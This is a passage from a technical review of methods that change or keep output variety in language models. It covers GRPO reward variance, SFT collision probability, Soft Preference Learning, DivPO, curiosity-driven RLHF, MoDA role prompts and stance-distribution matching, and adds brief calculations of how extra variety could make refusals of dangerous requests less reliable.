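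Activation steering has the worst record of the three, though the evidence is limited. In the earlier experiments that Tam describes, steering along the full partisan direction sometimes moved the text towards the wrong party. It also changed the register and led the model to invent political authorities. In the new experiment, feature steering left the advice essentially unchanged on a non-political prompt about cooking a steak. For the Instruct model, this is weak evidence that steering affects only political text, because the same edits hardly changed its political answers either.

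## Can further training change one behaviour, or keep variance in one domain?

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen a behaviour that the model already shows in some of its samples. If a model has lost nearly all its variance on a prompt, its samples are too similar for rewards to favour one much over another, and a developer who wants a new behaviour has to supply examples of it. Several training methods keep more variance than ordinary preference training does, but they usually reduce quality to some extent. Most of them increase variance on every kind of prompt, which doesn't suit a developer who wants varied stories and uniform refusals.

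### Why rewards need variance

GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, gives answer $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less so. If every answer gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group about what to do more often.

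Suppose a developer wants a model to ask a clarifying question before it gives legal advice. Each answer scores 1 if it does this and 0 if it doesn't, and each group has eight answers. If the model asks 1% of the time, the chance that no answer in a group scores 1 is $0.99^8$, or 92%. If it asks half the time, the chance that all eight answers get the same score is only $2 \times 0.5^8$, or 0.8%.

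| How often the model shows the behaviour | Groups of 8 with no signal | Groups of 64 with no signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 99% | 92.3% | 52.6% |

The bottom row matters for safety. When a model already refuses a dangerous request 99% of the time, most groups contain no failure to penalise, so rare failures are hard to train away for the same reason they are hard to find in testing. But a rare outcome is weighted heavily when it does appear. In a group of eight, a single success gets an advantage of 2.6, while each of the seven failures gets −0.4.

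DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, drops prompts on which every sample passed or every sample failed, and draws more prompts until the batch is full. At a success rate of 1%, filling a batch this way takes about 13 times as many groups. The filter stops groups with identical results from diluting each update, but it can't help with a behaviour that never appears, because it discards prompts on which every sample failed.

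In RLHF, exact ties are rare, but the reward model's scores can still be nearly equal. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that this slows training however accurate the reward model is. Their reward variance for a prompt is

$$V = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar{r}\big)^2$$

where $\bar{r}$ is now the model's average reward on that prompt. They derive a minimum time for training to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, and this minimum grows in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, with $V$ averaged over the training prompts. If $V$ is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer.

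An accurate reward model can still have this problem, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a language model gives three answers equally often. One reward model ranks them correctly but scores them 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502. Another scores them 0, 1 and 0.9, which puts the best two in the wrong order. The second reward model's variance is about 300,000 times larger, so the minimum training time with the accurate one is about 67 times longer. Developers usually rescale rewards, and GRPO does so within each group of answers, which enlarges small gaps between scores along with any noise in them. Razin and colleagues report that their experiments supported the theory, using models of up to 8 billion parameters and including GRPO. In some cases, training on a stand-in reward with higher variance gave better results than training on the true reward.

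Reward variance requires some output variance, because a model that gives the same answer every time always gets the same reward. But different outputs can still get similar rewards, as when eight refusals in different wordings all get about the same score. The paper proves that the same reward model can work well for training one language model and badly for another, because the scores have to differ among the answers that the particular model is likely to give. Dang and colleagues' heavily fine-tuned checkpoint had this problem in practice, improving slowly under GRPO because its solutions were too alike.

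### Teaching a behaviour that never appears

SFT trains on example answers whether or not the model would sample them. Its loss for an answer $y$ is $-\ln \pi(y)$, which is larger when the model gives that answer a lower probability. If the model gives the answer once in a million attempts, the loss is 13.8 nats and training starts to raise the probability immediately, whereas reinforcement learning would need a million samples on average to see the answer once. Cai and colleagues relied on this when they used a teacher's solutions to problems that their model had never solved.

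SFT can also give a model a particular spread of answers, provided that the examples have that spread. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures this with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

$$C(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)^2$$

If people split 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% over the four options in a survey, two random respondents agree 37.5% of the time, as they would if they chose among about 2.7 equally popular options. If two answers from a model agree twice as often, the equivalent number of options is only about 1.3.

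Before further training, three of the four small instruct models in the study had median collision rates 1.6 to 2.9 times those of real respondents to American and international surveys. After SFT on enough of the respondents' answers, all four came close to the human rate on all three surveys. For a dataset of people's solutions to programming problems, the measure was the similarity of two programs. The models started at 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level, and those above and below it both moved closer to it.

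The paper also proves that the gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence of the people's distribution from the model's. In the survey example, a divergence of 0.01 nats would keep the model's collision rate between 27.5% and 47.5%. Fitting the data closely therefore guarantees a similar amount of variety, but only on the kind of prompt in the data. Spectrum Tuning, the paper cited earlier for finding that instruct models are harder to steer, shares its name with a training method built on this idea. The method fine-tunes models on many tasks whose examples are drawn from a varied distribution.

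A developer who has thousands of human answers to the right questions can therefore restore variety with ordinary SFT. Most developers don't have such data for stories or advice, and training on answers from one or two other models reproduces those models' narrow range. The methods below instead try to keep variety during preference training.

### Separating the two halves of the KL penalty

Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which gives the entropy bonus inside the KL penalty its own weight, α, and leaves β on the pull towards the reference model:

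$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) + \alpha\,H(\pi) - \beta\,H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the model's answers, and $H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the average of $-\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ over them. The optimum is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\beta/\alpha}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\alpha}\right)$$

This is the ordinary RLHF optimum with every probability raised to the power β/α and then rescaled. The ratio α/β therefore acts as a temperature on whole answers, whereas the usual temperature setting acts on one token at a time. A whole-answer temperature never changes which answer is most likely, and it doesn't add a separate chance of error at each word.

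It also differs from using a larger β. In the earlier example, 60% of raters prefer A to B, but the reference model gives A only 10% of the time. Ordinary RLHF with β = 0.1 raises this to 86%. Doubling β to 0.2 pulls the model so far back towards the reference that A falls to 46% and B becomes more likely. Keeping β at 0.1 and setting α to 0.2 puts A at 72%, so B is more common than under ordinary RLHF but still less likely than A.

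The researchers trained Mistral 7B Instruct on the HH-RLHF preferences with the DPO version of the method, then compared it with ordinary DPO sampled at higher temperatures. Soft Preference Learning gave the better trade-off for all nine pairings of three quality measures with three diversity measures. It did better in six of the nine when DPO also used filters that remove improbable tokens. Quality still declined as α rose, but most of the text made sense even at a whole-answer temperature of 11, while DPO at an ordinary sampling temperature of 1.4 sometimes produced fragments of code and foreign characters.

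In mathematics, the extra variety helped only on hard problems with many attempts. On easy and medium problems, ordinary DPO did best. On the hardest GSM8K problems, which another model had needed more than 64 attempts to solve, Soft Preference Learning beat DPO by 10% with 128 attempts per problem, and needed only 84 to match DPO's result. Probably few of the 200 test problems were this hard, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

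The method also improved calibration on multiple-choice factual questions. DPO left the model less well calibrated than it was after SFT, but a larger α made it better calibrated than after SFT, with similar accuracy. This side effect is useful, but it shows that the method affects factual answers as well as chat.

The same reach could make refusals less reliable. In the earlier example of a dangerous request that 95% of raters want refused, a model at the ordinary optimum with β = 0.1 complies less than once in a trillion attempts. At a whole-answer temperature of 2, it complies about once in 2.5 million attempts, which is still negligible. At a temperature of 5, the rate is 0.28%, and someone who asks 100 times has a 24% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. The formula allows different values of α for stories and dangerous requests, but the experiments used one value for all the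 prompts in a run.

### Rewarding unusual answers

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps the DPO objective but changes the pairs the model trains on. In each pair, the preferred answer is rare and high-quality, and the rejected answer is common and low-quality. If eight of ten sampled jokes are about a mugging, a good joke on another subject becomes the preferred answer and a weak joke about a mugging becomes the rejected one.

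*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) compares DivPO with a newer method. On four sets of open-ended tasks, DivPO raised the average embedding distance between Qwen3-8B's answers from 0.164 to 0.271 when the model answered without reasoning first. Average accuracy on seven general benchmarks rose from 62.9% to 66.2%, although accuracy on school mathematics fell from 84.5% to 80.5%. With reasoning on, the embedding distance rose less, from 0.174 to 0.218, and average accuracy fell from 75.8% to 71.7%. The newer method's developers ran this test, so DivPO's own developers might have tuned it better.

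In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) add the incentive during reinforcement learning. They train a small extra network to predict the language model's internal state after each token. A poor prediction means the token has led to an unfamiliar state, so the language model receives a bonus proportional to the error, unless the token was its most probable choice. As the extra network improves, the bonus for reaching familiar states disappears.

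They trained four models with PPO on Reddit summaries, so this is RLHF in the strict sense. Each model wrote ten summaries per post at a temperature of 1. The table shows each measure after SFT, ordinary RLHF, and RLHF with the curiosity bonus, with similarity scores converted to embedding distances.

| Model | Distinct n-grams | Embedding distance | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0.40 / 0.21 / 0.28 | 0.46 / 0.30 / 0.33 | −0.52 / 0.90 / 0.95 |
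| Gemma 7B | 0.36 / 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.46 / 0.24 / 0.25 | 0.62 / 2.02 / 2.02 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.37 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.45 / 0.30 / 0.32 | −0.31 / 1.14 / 1.17 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 / 0.23 / 0.29 | 0.44 / 0.33 / 0.34 | 2.32 / 3.33 / 3.49 |

The bonus did not lower the reward score, though that score is weak evidence of quality because training aims to raise it. Depending on the model, the bonus restored 8% to 51% of the variety in wording that RLHF had removed, but only 6% to 18% of the variety in meaning. This difference is plausible because the bonus rewards single unexpected tokens, and using a synonym may be the easiest way to produce one.

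On instruction following, ordinary RLHF lowered Gemma 2B's embedding distance from 0.32 to 0.23, and the bonus raised it to 0.27. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF on that kind of task, so their result may not hold for other models.

The more direct correction by Sinha and colleagues, described earlier, divides each reward by how often its outcome occurred in the group. In their simplified setting, training then settles at

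$$p_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}$$

so that every outcome appears in proportion to its reward. Equally good outcomes become equally common, whatever the starting model preferred. On their two-dimensional grid, the distance between the learned distribution and this target fell from 0.028 with ordinary GRPO to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

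Even a model that meets the target can produce many mediocre answers. If one answer has a reward of 1 and ten mediocre answers have 0.1 each, half of the output should be mediocre. The method also needs a rule for deciding when two answers are the same outcome. Grid positions and molecules are easy to match, but eight sampled stories are nearly always eight different texts. Each then has a frequency of one in eight, so dividing rewards by frequency scales them all equally and has no effect unless someone first groups the stories by plot or theme.

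### Variety on request

All these methods build extra variety into the model's ordinary answers. *Forty Shades of Blue* instead tries to make it available on request. Its method, MoDA, puts a bare line such as "You are role 3" in the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede the user's message. During training, the model answers each prompt once in each of six roles, and the reward for answer $i$ is

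$$r_i = \lambda_q\,q_i + \lambda_d\,g_i\,d_i + \text{penalties}$$

Here $q_i$ is a quality score based on a reward model, and $d_i$ is the embedding distance from the answer to the most similar of the other five answers. The gate $g_i$ is 1 if the answer reaches a minimum quality and 0 otherwise. This minimum is based on five answers that the starting model gave to the same prompt. $\lambda_q$ and $\lambda_d$ weight quality and distance, and the penalties reduce the reward if an answer is too long, switches language or is badly formatted.

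Measuring each answer's distance to its nearest neighbour means that five near-identical copies receive almost no bonus, even if a sixth answer is very different. The gate stops the model from getting a bonus for answers that are merely odd. Rewarding diversity without quality increased variety further but gave the lowest accuracy of all the versions the researchers tried. Role labels without the training produced much less variety.

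When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the model gave 18 different shades before training and 40 after. The results on longer tasks were mixed. The table shows Qwen3-8B's scores before and after training, with each benchmark's own quality score.

| | No reasoning: distance | No reasoning: quality | Reasoning: distance | Reasoning: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | 0.224 → 0.470 | 4.58 → 5.47 | 0.258 → 0.800 | 4.90 → 3.39 |
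| Scientific hypotheses | 0.144 → 0.547 | 4.03 → 3.80 | 0.164 → 0.875 | 3.93 → 3.71 |
| Ideas for future papers | 0.155 → 0.176 | 4.25 → 3.96 | 0.136 → 0.194 | 3.79 → 3.68 |

With reasoning on, the distance between answers to prompts from real conversations reached 0.909. That is an average similarity of about 0.09, lower than the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for answers to unrelated prompts. The comparison is rough because the embedding models may differ, but some of the answers had probably stopped addressing the request. The fall in quality on NoveltyBench also suggests this.

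One printed example shows a milder version of the problem. The prompt asks for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The starting model produced *To Kill a Mockingbird* all six times. The six roles produced six different titles, but four of them contain the word "night", and one title, a Michael Connelly crime novel, is a doubtful answer.

According to the paper, leaving out the role line recovers the model's standard behaviour. If so, a developer could add roles for stories and omit them for facts. The benchmark scores without roles only partly support the paper's claim. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, average accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.2% and the TruthfulQA score from 22.2% to 57.9%. With reasoning, its school mathematics score fell from 90.3% to 83.9%. GLM-4-9B gained 63 points in school mathematics but lost about 10 on TruthfulQA and 16 on a test of common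 sense. Jumps this large may reflect changes in how the models format their answers more than in what they know, but either way the training altered the models' ordinary behaviour, often for the better.

Jain and colleagues, whose eight prompt types appeared at the start, also match variety to the task, but they do it during sampling, without changing the weights. They ask the model for answers that differ in ways suited to the type of prompt. They report that this increases variety where it is wanted and keeps answers consistent where they should be. Of the approaches here, this one most directly fits the aim of varied stories and stable facts. It depends on recognising the prompt type correctly, and it doesn't change how the model responds when someone simply asks once.

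### Setting the mix of perspectives

Dierking and colleagues offer another form of control, which they call stance-distribution matching. The developer chooses how often each perspective should appear in answers to a certain kind of question, and training maximises the usual reward while staying near that mix. Let $p(s)$ be the share of the model's answers that express perspective $s$, and $q(s)$ the developer's target. With $J(\pi)$ as the ordinary RLHF objective, the method maximises

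$$J(\pi) - \kappa \sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

The weight κ sets how firmly the target holds. At the optimum, the share of each perspective is a compromise between the target and the share $p_0(s)$ that ordinary RLHF would produce:

$$p^*(s) \propto p_0(s)^{\beta/(\beta+\kappa)}\; q(s)^{\kappa/(\beta+\kappa)}$$

Within each perspective, the answers keep the same relative probabilities that ordinary RLHF would give them, so the model can still learn to argue each side well.

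In the earlier example, where raters split 60/40 and the reference model gives both answers equally often, ordinary RLHF produces the majority answer 98.3% of the time at β = 0.1 and practically always at β = 0.01. With an even target and κ = 1, the share is 59% at β = 0.1 and stays just below 60% however small β becomes. A larger reward gap would still move the output further from the target. If the gap were 3 instead of 0.405, the majority answer's share would approach 95% as β shrank.

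One language model classifies each question as relevant or irrelevant to the chosen dimension, and another scores each answer on a seven-point scale from one side of the dimension to the other. The method is selective because only relevant questions get the extra term. The researchers tried it in two preliminary runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Each run rewarded one side of one cultural dimension and set a target for a different dimension.

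The model's default probability of taking the rewarded side rose from 43% to 97% in the first run and from 82% to 91% in the second. On the dimension with a target, the KL divergence from the target fell from 0.58 to 0.24 in the first run and from 1.12 to 0.67 in the second. The second improvement came mostly from a drop in neutral answers, from 24% to 14%. Dierking and colleagues attribute the weaker result to overlap, since many of the questions about individualism also involved the dimension they were rewarding, which makes it harder to change one behaviour alone.

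The runs are the clearest attempt in this literature to push one trait while holding another near a chosen mix, but they are small, and the paper reports no matching run that used the reward without the target. The improvement also does not necessarily mean that answers to the same prompt vary more. The method pools answers across questions, so a model could meet an even target by always taking one side on half the questions and the other side on the rest. A user who asks one question would then still see only one view. The researchers defend pooling by arguing that the overall mix matters more in use than variation when someone repeats a request. The paper also leaves open whether the method preserves steerability.

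### Stories, facts and refusals together

None of the training experiments described here shows that a developer can restore variety in creative writing while leaving both factual answers and refusals unchanged. *Forty Shades of Blue* comes closest, since it measured open-ended diversity alongside mathematics and factual knowledge, but none of its eleven benchmarks tests harmful requests. The paper warns that more varied output could include more misleading or unsafe answers. The main experiments by Slocum and colleagues covered chat, mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Sun and colleagues worked on summaries and general instructions, and the stance-matching runs dealt only with cultural values.

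Verbalized Sampling had a broader check, covering stories, facts and safety, but it is a prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

A test of training would need to sample the same model repeatedly on all three kinds of prompt, before and after training, because averages can hide a change in how failures are spread. For refusals, twenty samples per prompt would be far too few to detect a rise in the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.3%.
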